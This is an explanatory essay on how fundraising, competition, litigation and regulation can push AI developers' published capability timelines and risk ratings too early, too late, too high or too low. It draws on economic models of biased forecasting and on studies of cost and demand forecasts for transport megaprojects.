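# Incentives that distort the capability and risk forecasts AI developers publish

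## What AI developers publish about timelines and risk, and how it can mislead

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also publish many statements about when AI will gain new abilities, what their latest models can do, and how likely those models are to contribute to a disaster. Legislators, investors and the public rely on these statements because they have few other sources of information. The developers run the models, hold most of the test results and decide which results to release.

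AI developers raise billions of dollars, compete with rivals and lobby over the laws that will bind them, so they have a stake in what people believe about their technology. Some critics have concluded that developers skew their forecasts to serve these interests. The critics may be right, but a forecast can be wrong for other reasons, and the incentives do not all push forecasts in the same direction.

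### The statements at issue

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will gain some ability. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI might be only six months to a year from being able to command a swarm of agents (AI programs that act with little supervision) that could seize control of the whole internet. Ortutay reported the warning in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

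Some published claims describe what a model can do today. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that cybersecurity defenders had used Claude, the company's model, to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Other capability claims rest on standard measurements, and forecasters quote the time horizon most. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It indicates how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work alone.

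Developers publish risk ratings in system cards, which accompany new models, and in risk reports, which set out a developer's argument about how likely its models are to contribute to catastrophic harm. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Many ratings depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer or a law defines in advance and that triggers extra safeguards or duties when a model reaches it.

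Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus, on Form S-1, that lists risk factors, meaning whatever could hurt investors. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 includes a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

Some of these statements are much easier to refute than others. Anyone can check a dated forecast once the date passes, provided that the forecaster defined the event. An outsider with access to the model can repeat a capability test. A rating of "low" risk is harder to refute. If the true chance of a catastrophe this year is either 1% or 10%, a year without one is likely in both cases, and it favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Almost nothing could refute a risk factor, because the company claims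 only that something might happen.

### Why forecasts go wrong

Say that a developer publishes the date P for some event, privately believes the date will be B, and the event happens at T. Then:

P − T = (P − B) + (B − T)

The left side, P − T, is the visible error. B − T is the honest error in the developer's belief, and P − B is the shading, the difference between what the developer believes and what it publishes. A missed date reveals only the sum of the two. If a company publishes 2027 and the event comes in 2030, the three-year error may come from mistaken belief, shading, or both. A correct date doesn't prove honesty either, since a company that believed 2033 but published 2030 to please its investors could turn out to be exactly right.

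Plain error is mistaken belief that isn't skewed in any particular direction. Optimism bias is the sincere expectation that one's own project will go better or faster than similar projects have gone. Strategic misrepresentation is publishing a figure that the forecaster does not believe, or has deliberately skewed, to win approval, money or advantage. Researchers who study cost overruns in megaprojects have long argued over how much to blame on each. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, came close to accusing AI companies of strategic misrepresentation in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), saying that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off".

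Selection effects can also make published forecasts misleading, even if no forecaster is biased or deceitful. Suppose ten forecasters honestly estimate when an event will happen. The event is in fact ten years away, and their errors are normally distributed around the true date with a standard deviation of three years. On average, the earliest of the ten forecasts will be about 4.6 years too early. If the person who made it is the one who starts a company or whom journalists quote, the public hears a sincere forecast of about five years.

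Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go and work at the companies betting on them. He was explaining why company leaders and academics disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that equals or surpasses people at most intellectual work). In early 2025 the leaders spoke of AGI as close, while more than three quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to achieve it. Kersting addressed the same disagreement, but neither Kersting nor Ó hÉigeartaigh offered evidence of what the executives privately believed. Without that evidence, the disagreement is consistent with both of their explanations.

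Forecasts can also miss because of uncertainty alone. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2027, there should be a 70% chance that it doesn't happen by then. People who don't sell AI models also get dates wrong, sometimes by predicting slower progress than occurs.

A forecasting panel is a group of people whom a research organisation asks for predictions, usually at intervals. The organisation records their answers so that anyone can compare them with what happens. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for example, surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record at prediction.

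In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, LEAP asked for predictions of the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that the panel expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks, though nobody supposes that the panellists were lying.

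### Misleading without a false sentence

A developer can mislead its readers deceitfully without missing a forecast date or publishing a single false sentence.

Hedged wording is the easiest way to mislead people about timelines, and people do it unintentionally. When Amodei said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", he gave the early end of a range. No outcome could have proved him wrong, but listeners remember the year. Stated goals can mislead in a similar way. A listener could easily mistake OpenAI's aim of building an automated research intern by September 2026 for a prediction.

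Technical measurements can mislead in a similar way. METR put the 50% time horizon of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. A company that quotes the number without these conditions says nothing false, but readers may think the agent has an even chance at any two-hour job.

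Omissions are harder for readers to notice. In autumn 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore presents its conclusions without most of the support for them. Readers know this because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. Without such a notice, they would have no way of telling what was missing.

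Sometimes a developer publishes a fact and hardly anyone notices it. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had run 133 million contractor exchanges over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. Most of the press led with the misalignment rating instead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Journalists chose that emphasis at least as much as Anthropic did.

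Developers can revise the thresholds they set for their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous edition. A revision may improve a poorly set threshold, but anyone who compares "not crossed" in one report with "not crossed" in the next may be comparing results against different thresholds. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is also a matter of judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR endorsed the company's view that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

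Assessments of AI models increasingly depend on judgement because some tests no longer measure gains in capability. Axios reported that Anthropic acknowledged being less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete evaluations no longer registered such gains. METR has the same problem and marks its own measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. When a test can't distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one, someone has to decide what to report, and hope or interest can influence that decision without anyone falsifying a result.

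These problems also occur outside companies. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its account of the panel, after critics found an error in how it had framed a survey question.

### Which way the incentives push

The table sets out the direction in which each incentive would tilt a developer's statements if the developer gave in to it.

| Incentive | Timelines | Danger |
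|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Too short | Too low, for the company's own products |
| Avoiding lawsuits from shareholders | Too long, or no date at all | Too high |
| Winning customers and staff from rivals | Too short | Too low |
| Getting governments to adopt rules that suit the company | Too short | Too high |
| Escaping costly rules or a delayed release | Too long | Too low |

Some of these incentives are easy to see, or at least to suspect. Barfield observed that predictions of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called their models dangerous and asked for regulation and independent testing. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that analysts and former government evaluators thought the companies were seeking public favour and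 trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, just when they needed fresh capital before listing on the stock market. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both replies carry some weight, since a share sale does not explain a position a company took years earlier, and pausing training is a bigger sacrifice than giving a speech. Scientists outside the companies, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have also issued warnings.

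Warnings of danger can also serve as advertising. Kersting caricatured the companies' message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", which is as much a claim to power as an admission of risk. This complicates the first row of the table, because a warning about what AI may soon do can attract the same investors whom a warning about the present product would frighten.

Whether a company overstates or understates a danger may also depend on which danger it is discussing. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in weapons. If Shoker is right, a developer might overstate a distant danger and understate a present one in the same speech.

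These incentives also operate at the same time. Within two weeks around the start of June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published warnings that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet, and filed confidential papers to go public, as Stan recounted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026).

The hypothesis that developers exaggerate is therefore too simple. If it covers both ratings that are too high and ratings that are too low, no evidence could count against it. A usable hypothesis has to specify the statement, the audience and what the developer gains. One example is that a company about to raise money will give investors shorter timelines than its own researchers believe.

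### Five tests for shading

Outsiders seldom see B, the private belief, so most of the evidence has to come from patterns across many statements. Five of these patterns are worth looking for.

1. The errors lean one way. Ten independent forecasts, each as likely to be early as late, would all fall on the same side about once in 500 tries. AI forecasts are seldom independent, though, since a single breakthrough or obstacle can move all of them together.
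2. The errors do not shrink with experience. A forecaster who wants to be right and can see the results ought to improve.
3. The errors lean toward the forecaster's gain. This is most telling where gain and hope part company. An enthusiast would be expected to play down the danger of the enthusiast's own product, so an inflated danger that happens to help with regulators needs some other explanation.
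4. Statements differ between private and public, or between one audience and another.
5. Statements change when the penalty for a false one changes, as it does when a private company starts selling shares to the public.

Sincere people can produce the patterns in tests 1 to 3. Their optimism may survive repeated disappointment, and selection will keep replacing those who learn better with new enthusiasts. Forecasts that differ between audiences, or change suddenly when the law changes, are more direct evidence about P − B.

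Prospectuses still need careful reading. Nolan noted that Amodei has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubted that an investor who read only the prospectus would come away with anything like that figure. He found existential risk "mentioned briefly only in the passive voice" and accused the company of playing the danger down. Nolan called the same document's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Some of the difference in tone arises because a prospectus is written by lawyers and serves a different purpose from an interview. A new penalty also has an innocent effect, because it gives honest forecasters a reason to recheck their figures.

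## How an incentive moves a published forecast

A developer that would gain from an early date still has to choose how early a date to publish. Hardly anyone will notice if the date is a month too early, but the company could lose its credibility if it is five years too early. Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly among company managers and stock analysts. Some of their models predict how far an incentive will push a forecast, and others show how published forecasts can mislead even when nobody lies.

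### Shading under a penalty

Let s be the number of months of shading towards an earlier date. Each month of shading earns the developer b, perhaps because investors pay more for shares in a company that seems close to its goal. With probability p, someone detects the shading, and the developer then loses c times s². Squaring s makes large distortions far more costly than small ones. The developer's expected net gain is:

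bs − pcs²

A little more shading adds to the gain at a rate of b per month and to the expected loss at a rate of 2pcs. The developer does best where the two are equal:

s = b / (2pc)

Suppose b is 4 and c is 2, both in millions of dollars, and the chance of detection is 0.25. The best amount of shading is then four months, which brings in $16 million against an expected loss of $8 million. Eight months of shading would bring in $32 million, but the expected loss would also be $32 million.

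The first month of distortion earns $4 million and adds only $0.5 million to the expected loss. Under this kind of penalty, even a weak incentive produces some shading, unless the people who write the forecast dislike lying for its own sake, which the formula leaves out. A flat fine, by contrast, could deter small distortions, but a company that had decided to risk the fine would have no reason to keep its distortion small.

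Independent review and records of how similar forecasts turned out both raise p, because they give outsiders something to compare the forecast with. Legal liability raises c. Doubling the chance of detection to 0.5 cuts the shading from four months to two, and doubling c has the same effect. But p and c are multiplied, so a severe penalty has little effect if detection is very unlikely. If p were 0.01, as it might be for a rating that almost nothing could refute, c would have to be 25 times as large to hold the shading to four months.

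Evidence from the stock market suggests that managers respond to the chance of detection. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) compared American managers' earnings forecasts with the earnings their companies later reported. When bias was hard for investors to detect, companies in financial distress made more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones. Companies in industries with few competitors made more pessimistic forecasts than companies elsewhere, perhaps to discourage newcomers.

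There is less evidence on penalties. Rogers and Stocken cite earlier research by Frankel, McNichols and Wilson, who found that managers' forecasts were unbiased when their companies were raising capital, a time when the threat of lawsuits is severe. That fits the formula, though companies that are raising capital may differ from others in ways besides legal risk. Earnings forecasts are also much easier to check than AI timelines, because an audited report shows the actual earnings, usually within a year, and no comparable audit exists for the arrival of AGI.

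### Readers who see through the shading

Readers who know b, p and c can calculate the four months and add them back. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) works through a model of this kind, based on a 1989 paper by the economist Jeremy Stein. In the example, the model implies that a company that expects an ability in 24 months publishes a forecast of 20, and readers correctly infer 24.

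Readers are not misled, but the company would be worse off if it stopped shading. If it published its true forecast of 24 months, readers would still add four months and infer 28. It therefore keeps shading, at an expected loss of $8 million, and gains nothing. It would welcome a rule that prevented shading, provided that readers knew about the rule.

Readers correct the forecast less accurately when they're unsure of the incentive. Jiang explains a version by Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) in which only managers know how much they want to raise the share price. Investors then remove the right amount of bias on average but get individual cases wrong, so they give every report less weight. Suppose that readers' uncertainty about the incentive, converted into months of shading by the formula above, is as large as their uncertainty about the company's real belief. A forecast one month earlier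 then moves their estimate by only about 0.68 months, even if the company is honest.

Jiang cites a test of this prediction by Ferri and colleagues, who used American companies' 2006 disclosures of executive pay. They found that investors respond less to earnings reports when they're less certain what managers want. Readers of AI developers' forecasts probably face a worse problem. The developers' incentives conflict, so readers may not even know whether to add months to a forecast or subtract them.

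### Talk without a penalty

Statements that nobody can refute carry no penalty. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it's true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants a somewhat different outcome.

Suppose a developer knows when an ability will arrive, but readers know only that it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. Readers want to prepare for the true date. The developer wants them to prepare for a date one year sooner, and they know this. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the date readers prepare for and the date that side wants them to prepare for.

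Exact dates cannot be credible in this situation. If readers believed them, a developer that expected the ability in six years would say five. Readers would learn to add a year, the developer would subtract another, and so on. Nothing stops this escalation here, unlike in the model with a penalty, where the rising expected loss does.

The developer can still credibly send two vague messages, "within seven years" and "later". Readers who hear "within seven years" prepare for the middle of that range, 3.5 years from now, and readers who hear "later" prepare for 8.5. A developer that expects the ability in exactly seven years would like them to prepare for year six. Six is 2.5 years from both 3.5 and 8.5, so this developer has no preference between the messages. Developers that expect the ability sooner prefer "within seven years", and those that expect it later prefer "later", so whichever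 message a developer sends is true.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the general rule for an example of this type. Applied to dates, it requires each range to be longer than the one after it by four times the shift the developer wants in readers' actions. For a shift of one year, a seven-year range followed by a three-year range satisfies the rule. Three ranges would need more than 12 years in total, but only ten are available. A third message becomes possible if the developer wants a shift of less than ten months. If it wants a shift of 2.5 years or more, nothing it says is credible, because two ranges would have to differ by at least ten years, which leaves no time for "later" to cover.

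The two messages reduce readers' typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from about 2.9 years to about 1.8. Wolitzky points out that more exact messages would help both sides, because the developer also loses when readers are badly informed, but the developer can't make such messages believable. This is one possible explanation for the hedged wording in many AI timelines. A forecaster may be vague because no one would believe a precise date.

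"Later" also tells readers more than "within seven years", since it narrows the date to a range of three years instead of seven. Readers can learn more from a message that goes against the speaker's interest. Investors seem to behave accordingly. Blanes i Vidal (2003) found that they react more to bad news than to good news from stock analysts who may be biased towards optimism. But investors can trust bad news too much. Rogers and Stocken found that investors discounted managers' good news immediately but at first took bad news at face value, even though it was also predictably biased. Readers may likewise place too much trust in a developer's warning about its own technology if they overlook what the developer could gain from it.

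The example may still overstate how informative developers' forecasts are. It assumes that the developer wants readers' beliefs to differ from the truth by a fixed amount, so a company that expects a distant date wants a later response than one that expects a near date. A company that wants as much investment as possible, whatever the truth, has no such reason to vary its message with what it expects. On a single yes-or-no question, such as whether to invest, its cheap talk conveys no information.

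Readers who ignore a developer's claim that two abilities are close might still believe its claim about which will come first. Wolitzky describes a similar example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and wants only to make a sale. The seller can credibly tell a buyer which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because a seller with even a slight preference for selling one of the goods would recommend that one whether or not it was better.

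*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. A date for AGI that a developer gives in an interview is close to cheap talk, while a test result that outsiders can repeat is close to verifiable disclosure.

Developers also address several audiences, while the basic cheap-talk model has a single reader. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and began helping defenders fix them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this case to introduce a model in which a warning reaches both defenders and a competing laboratory. In the model, the evidence of danger is verifiable, so the warning can't be false. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the competitor may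 conclude that it's falling behind and speed up its own research.

In Ding's model, a more advanced laboratory withholds warnings more often than a less advanced one because it has more to lose if a competitor speeds up. Every published warning in the model is accurate, but the set of published warnings is misleading because the laboratories with the most advanced systems are underrepresented. Paying laboratories to report would lead them to publish more warnings, but over a range of payments it would also make the competitor more likely to speed up after each one.

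### Honest estimates and a biased choice

Selection effects can be large in competitive bidding. Suppose that five builders bid for a job that will cost 100. Each makes an honest estimate and bids it. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the lowest bid wins.

The lowest of five such estimates falls, on average, 1.163 standard deviations below the true value. The average winning bid is therefore 100 − 1.163 × 20, or about 77. The job costs 100, an overrun of about 30%. With two bidders the overrun is about 13%, and with ten about 44%. Adding bidders makes the winning estimate less accurate, even though the bidders are no less honest or skilled.

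*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the winner's curse affects any decision-maker who takes uncertain estimates at face value and picks the most attractive one. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) used it to argue that cost overruns on roads and railways do not prove deceit.

Checking the winning builder's honesty more closely would find nothing wrong, because the builder published what it believed. Holding it liable for a missed estimate would punish it for being unlucky, although it might also teach builders to add a margin before they bid. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value expected from similar cases before choosing, and moving less reliable estimates further. If similar jobs have cost 100 on average, and that average is as good a guide as the builder's own estimate, an estimate of 70 becomes 85.

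Investors and journalists choose among AI timelines, but the arithmetic for builders doesn't transfer directly because it assumes independent errors, and AI forecasters' errors tend to be correlated. If half of the variance in the builders' errors were shared, the average winning bid would be about 84 and the overrun about 20%. A buyer with five bids can also see the four that lost, but nobody has a list of the people who might have founded an AI company but expected progress to be too slow. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much to correct the forecasts of the people who did found one.

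### Forecasting for a reputation

Forecasters may also distort their predictions because they want to seem good at forecasting. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that this wish can push forecasts towards the consensus or away from it, depending on how the forecaster earns a reputation.

Suppose the public consensus puts an ability ten years away, while a forecaster's private evidence points to four years. If the two sources are equally reliable, an honest forecaster weights them equally and publishes a forecast of seven years.

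Suppose the forecaster wants to seem well informed, and readers will later infer its private evidence from the forecast and compare that evidence with what happened. Readers who assume the forecast is honest will conclude from a forecast of seven that the evidence pointed to four. But the forecaster expects the outcome to be seven, so it wants readers to think its evidence pointed to seven. An honest forecaster with such evidence would publish 8.5, halfway between seven and ten, so this forecaster publishes 8.5 too. This lowers the weight on its private evidence from 0.5 to 0.25.

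This works only while readers don't expect it. Once they do, precise forecasts stop being credible, as in the cheap-talk model, and readers can learn only coarse information such as "early" or "late". Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that wanting to look like a good forecaster makes forecasts worse.

A contest has the opposite effect. When only the most accurate of many forecasters wins a prize, a forecaster near the consensus must share the prize with many others if the consensus proves right. Moving slightly away from an honest forecast barely reduces the chance of being right but reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize. In equilibrium, the weight on private evidence rises to about 0.62, and the forecaster in the example publishes about 6.3 years.

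| What the forecaster is rewarded for | Weight on private evidence | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 7 years |
| Seeming well informed, to readers who assume honesty | 0.25 | 8.5 years |
| Winning a contest | 0.62 | 6.3 years |

Neither motive in itself favours early dates. If the private evidence had pointed to 16 years, the honest forecast would have been 13 years, the cautious forecast 11.5 and the contestant's about 13.7. A contest should therefore produce some forecasts that are too early and some that are too late. If AI developers publish only forecasts that are too early, a contest for accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

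Ottaviani and Sørensen cite several studies in which stock analysts exaggerated instead of following the crowd. Other economists have questioned the strength of such evidence, since one surprise can make many analysts wrong at once. Real forecasters probably have mixed motives, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) later combined reputation, contests and outright bias in a single model.

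The contest model may understate how much AI executives are tempted to exaggerate. Contestants in the model win only if their forecasts turn out to be right, which limits how extreme those forecasts get. But a chief executive who predicts a dramatic breakthrough gets headlines immediately, years before anyone can judge the prediction.

### When the forecaster controls the outcome

Ottaviani and Sørensen assume in their main model that forecasters cannot affect what they predict and don't care how others act on the forecast. These assumptions fit an economist who predicts next year's growth, but not AI developers, who build what they are forecasting and need investors to act on the forecast.

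Publishing a date can therefore help make it come true. Suppose a developer would reach some goal in 36 months with its present funds but publishes a forecast of 32. The announcement attracts enough money to bring the true date forward to 33 months, so an outsider who later checks the forecast sees an error of one month. The published date was one month earlier than the developer expected if it foresaw the effect of the money, and four months earlier if it didn't. The outsider can't tell from the dates alone which case occurred, or whether the forecast was close because the developer predicted well or because the announcement raised money.

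A developer may also define success itself or judge whether it has met its own milestones. It can then release a weaker system on the promised date and declare the goal met. This lowers p, the chance of detection in the shading formula. If p drops from 0.25 to 0.05, the best amount of shading for the developer rises from four months to 20. The visible error may shrink at the same time, because the developer has changed the definition of success to fit the date.

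A forecast of danger can prevent the events it predicts. A developer that warns of cyberattacks and helps defenders repair their software may stop the attacks. Critics could then call the warning exaggerated, but the absence of attacks would not be evidence either way unless someone could estimate what would have happened without the repairs.

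## Cost and demand forecasts in megaprojects and defence procurement

People who want to build railways, bridges and weapons also publish forecasts while they compete for money. Many of their projects are finished, so researchers can compare the forecasts with the results. In the best-known comparison, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) examined 258 transport projects worth about US$90 billion and concluded that lying best explained the errors in their cost estimates. Other researchers broadly accept that large projects tend to cost more than planned, but many dispute the charge of lying.

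### Estimates and final costs

The sample took four years to assemble because public accounts seldom follow one project from approval to completion, and owners are reluctant to publicise overruns. The researchers found figures for 343 projects and dropped 85, mostly because the figures were unreliable or because someone had calculated the overrun before construction ended. The remaining 258 projects were in 20 countries and were completed between 1927 and 1998.

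The researchers measured each project's overrun as the difference between its final construction cost and the cost decision-makers expected when they decided to build, adjusted for inflation and expressed as a percentage of the estimate. A railway estimated at €100 million that ended up costing €145 million therefore has an overrun of 45%. When the researchers could find no estimate from the time of the decision, they used the nearest one available, usually a later one, which probably made the overrun look smaller.

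| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 |
| All | 258 | 27.6% | 38.7 |

The final cost exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects. Individual results varied widely. For rail projects, the range within one standard deviation of the average overrun was 6% to 83%.

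The researchers also checked whether estimates had improved over time. The year of decision made no statistically significant difference to the overrun among the 111 projects where it was known, and neither did the year of completion among 246 projects. They concluded that estimators had learned nothing in 70 years, which is a little stronger than the test allows. Because overruns vary so much, the test could have missed a modest improvement, though probably not a large one.

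The sample contained every project with usable data, so it was not random. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspected that it understated overruns, because well-run projects keep better records and owners prefer to release flattering figures. Their one piece of evidence was that a group of Swedish road projects whose figures came from the national auditor had significantly higher overruns than the roads in the full sample.

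### From overruns to lying

The argument that forecasters lied rests on ruling out technical explanations, such as poor data, imperfect methods and bad luck. If these were the cause, the researchers reasoned, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and would become more accurate as methods improved. Neither was true. Nobody can predict which geological problem a particular tunnel project will have, but past tunnels show that some problem is likely, and an honest estimate would include money for it.

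Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected optimism bias as the main cause of the errors, although it would explain why the errors are mostly in one direction. They argued that people learn from experience. An inexperienced planner might be too hopeful once or twice, but the researchers did not believe that a whole profession could keep deceiving itself for 70 years.

The remaining explanations for low cost estimates were economic and political. Engineers, builders and landowners earn more if a project goes ahead, and politicians get a new project to inaugurate. American cities compete for limited federal transit grants, so a city that estimates its costs honestly may lose to one that understates them. The penalties for a low estimate are slight. Some forecasters said they kept estimates low for the public's benefit, to discourage contractors from spending more. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that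 a low estimate can get a bad project built, or a worse project built in place of a better one. They classed deliberate underestimation as lying because it is intended to deceive.

The argument by elimination has two gaps. The first is that honest errors should fall evenly on both sides only if the projects that get built are a random draw from those proposed, and they aren't. Suppose a government has three options that would all cost the same, receives an honest, independent estimate for each, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. If each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the chosen one will be too low seven times in eight, or 87.5% of the time, which is very close to the 86% in the sample.

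The argument also assumes that forecasters would learn. A city may build one metro in a generation, and the people who estimated its cost may have changed jobs long before it opens. Flyvbjerg and colleagues were more careful in the body of the paper than in its summary, writing that they had not finally proved lying to be the main cause and that someone should interview a large number of forecasters to find out.

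Optimistic forecasts can mislead private investors as well as taxpayers. Eurotunnel, which owned the Channel Tunnel, sold shares to the public in 1987. Its prospectus described the tunnelling techniques as "well proven" and called 10% a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects* (Flyvbjerg, 2007) adds that its benefits were half those forecast. The World Bank calls the thinking behind such estimates the "EGAP principle", for "everything goes according to plan". The outcome they describe may be possible, but investors go wrong when they treat the best case as the likely one. Eurotunnel's prospectus misled investors, but the overrun alone isn't enough to tell whether the directors knew the forecast was unrealistic.

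### Forecasts of passengers and traffic

After studying costs, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl examined demand in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005). They compared the traffic planners forecast at the time of the decision to build with the traffic in the first year of operation, for 27 railways and 183 roads in 14 countries.

Rail passenger numbers were on average 51% lower than forecast, so the forecasts were about 106% too high. These figures exclude two German railways that the researchers treated as outliers. Including them reduces the shortfall to about 40% and the overestimate to 65%, so the two projects greatly affect the size of the average error but not its direction.

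Road forecasts were also poor, with half of them off by more than 20%. But they were too low about as often as too high, and actual traffic averaged 9.5% above the forecast. This contrast is better evidence of bias than the rail figures alone, because traffic is hard to predict on any route, and difficulty cannot explain why only the rail forecasts err so strongly in the direction promoters want. Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed out that competition for funds is usually fiercer for rail than for roads. American states, for example, receive most of their highway money by formula. Politicians who want people to leave their cars may also dislike a forecast of empty trains.

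The researchers collected explanations for the errors in 234 projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation for rail but not among the main ones for roads. Some explanations came from project managers and others from researchers, and the data do not fully separate the two. A researcher's suspicion that a manager slanted a forecast is much weaker evidence than a manager's admission.

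Danish road forecasts in the same study weaken the argument that a persistent error must be deliberate. Over about a decade from the late 1970s, their average error grew from 3% to 55% because traffic far exceeded the forecasts. The forecasters had adjusted their models after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, when Danes drove less, and they kept the new assumptions after traffic recovered. Flyvbjerg and colleagues treated this as an honest mistake, and the forecasters had nothing obvious to gain from underestimating traffic for years.

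### What planners admitted

Because errors alone cannot show what a forecaster privately believed, a few researchers have asked forecasters directly. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on public transport projects in the United States. Interviewees often described having to "cook" the numbers, whether or not they could justify them technically, because their superiors wanted a project to go ahead. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts to please a local elected official.

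In 2002, Flyvbjerg and colleagues relied heavily on Wachs's interviews and knew of no other study in which such people had talked. They described the work as small-sample research and did not say how many people were interviewed. Wachs acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial, but still suggested that the practice was "nearly universal".

In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI interviewed officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large British transport projects. One interviewee said of project approval, "It's all about passing the test." Flyvbjerg later quoted another, a planner from a local transport authority: "You will often as a planner know the real costs." The planner said it was difficult to report that a budget was too low, because councillors and private partners knew that high costs would hurt their chances of national funding.

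These admissions prove that some planners under pressure shaded their forecasts and held back what they knew. They also show that local politicians did not always want a better forecast, since a realistic one could have lost them the project. But a handful of quotations, however typical the interviewer thinks them, cannot show how many other planners did the same or how much of the average overrun this caused. The American and British interviews therefore don't support Flyvbjerg's argument that they rule out honest error and optimism as the cause wherever political pressure is high.

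In *No Lying Game*, an Access Magazine comment on the 2002 study, former transport magazine editor Luci Yamamoto argued that most promoters sincerely believe their numbers rather than lying about them. They are convinced that the new railway is the right answer and, without noticing, arrive at the estimates it needs. In the notation used earlier, P − B would then be zero, because the published forecast matches the private belief and there is no hidden second set of figures. The incentive has distorted the belief itself.

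### The critics and the reply

In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) criticised nearly every part of the 2002 study and described its conclusions as "akin to being fake news". The two, who worked on engineering and construction management at Australian universities, objected to the study's baseline, its treatment of changes to projects, and its choice between error and lie as explanations for underestimated costs.

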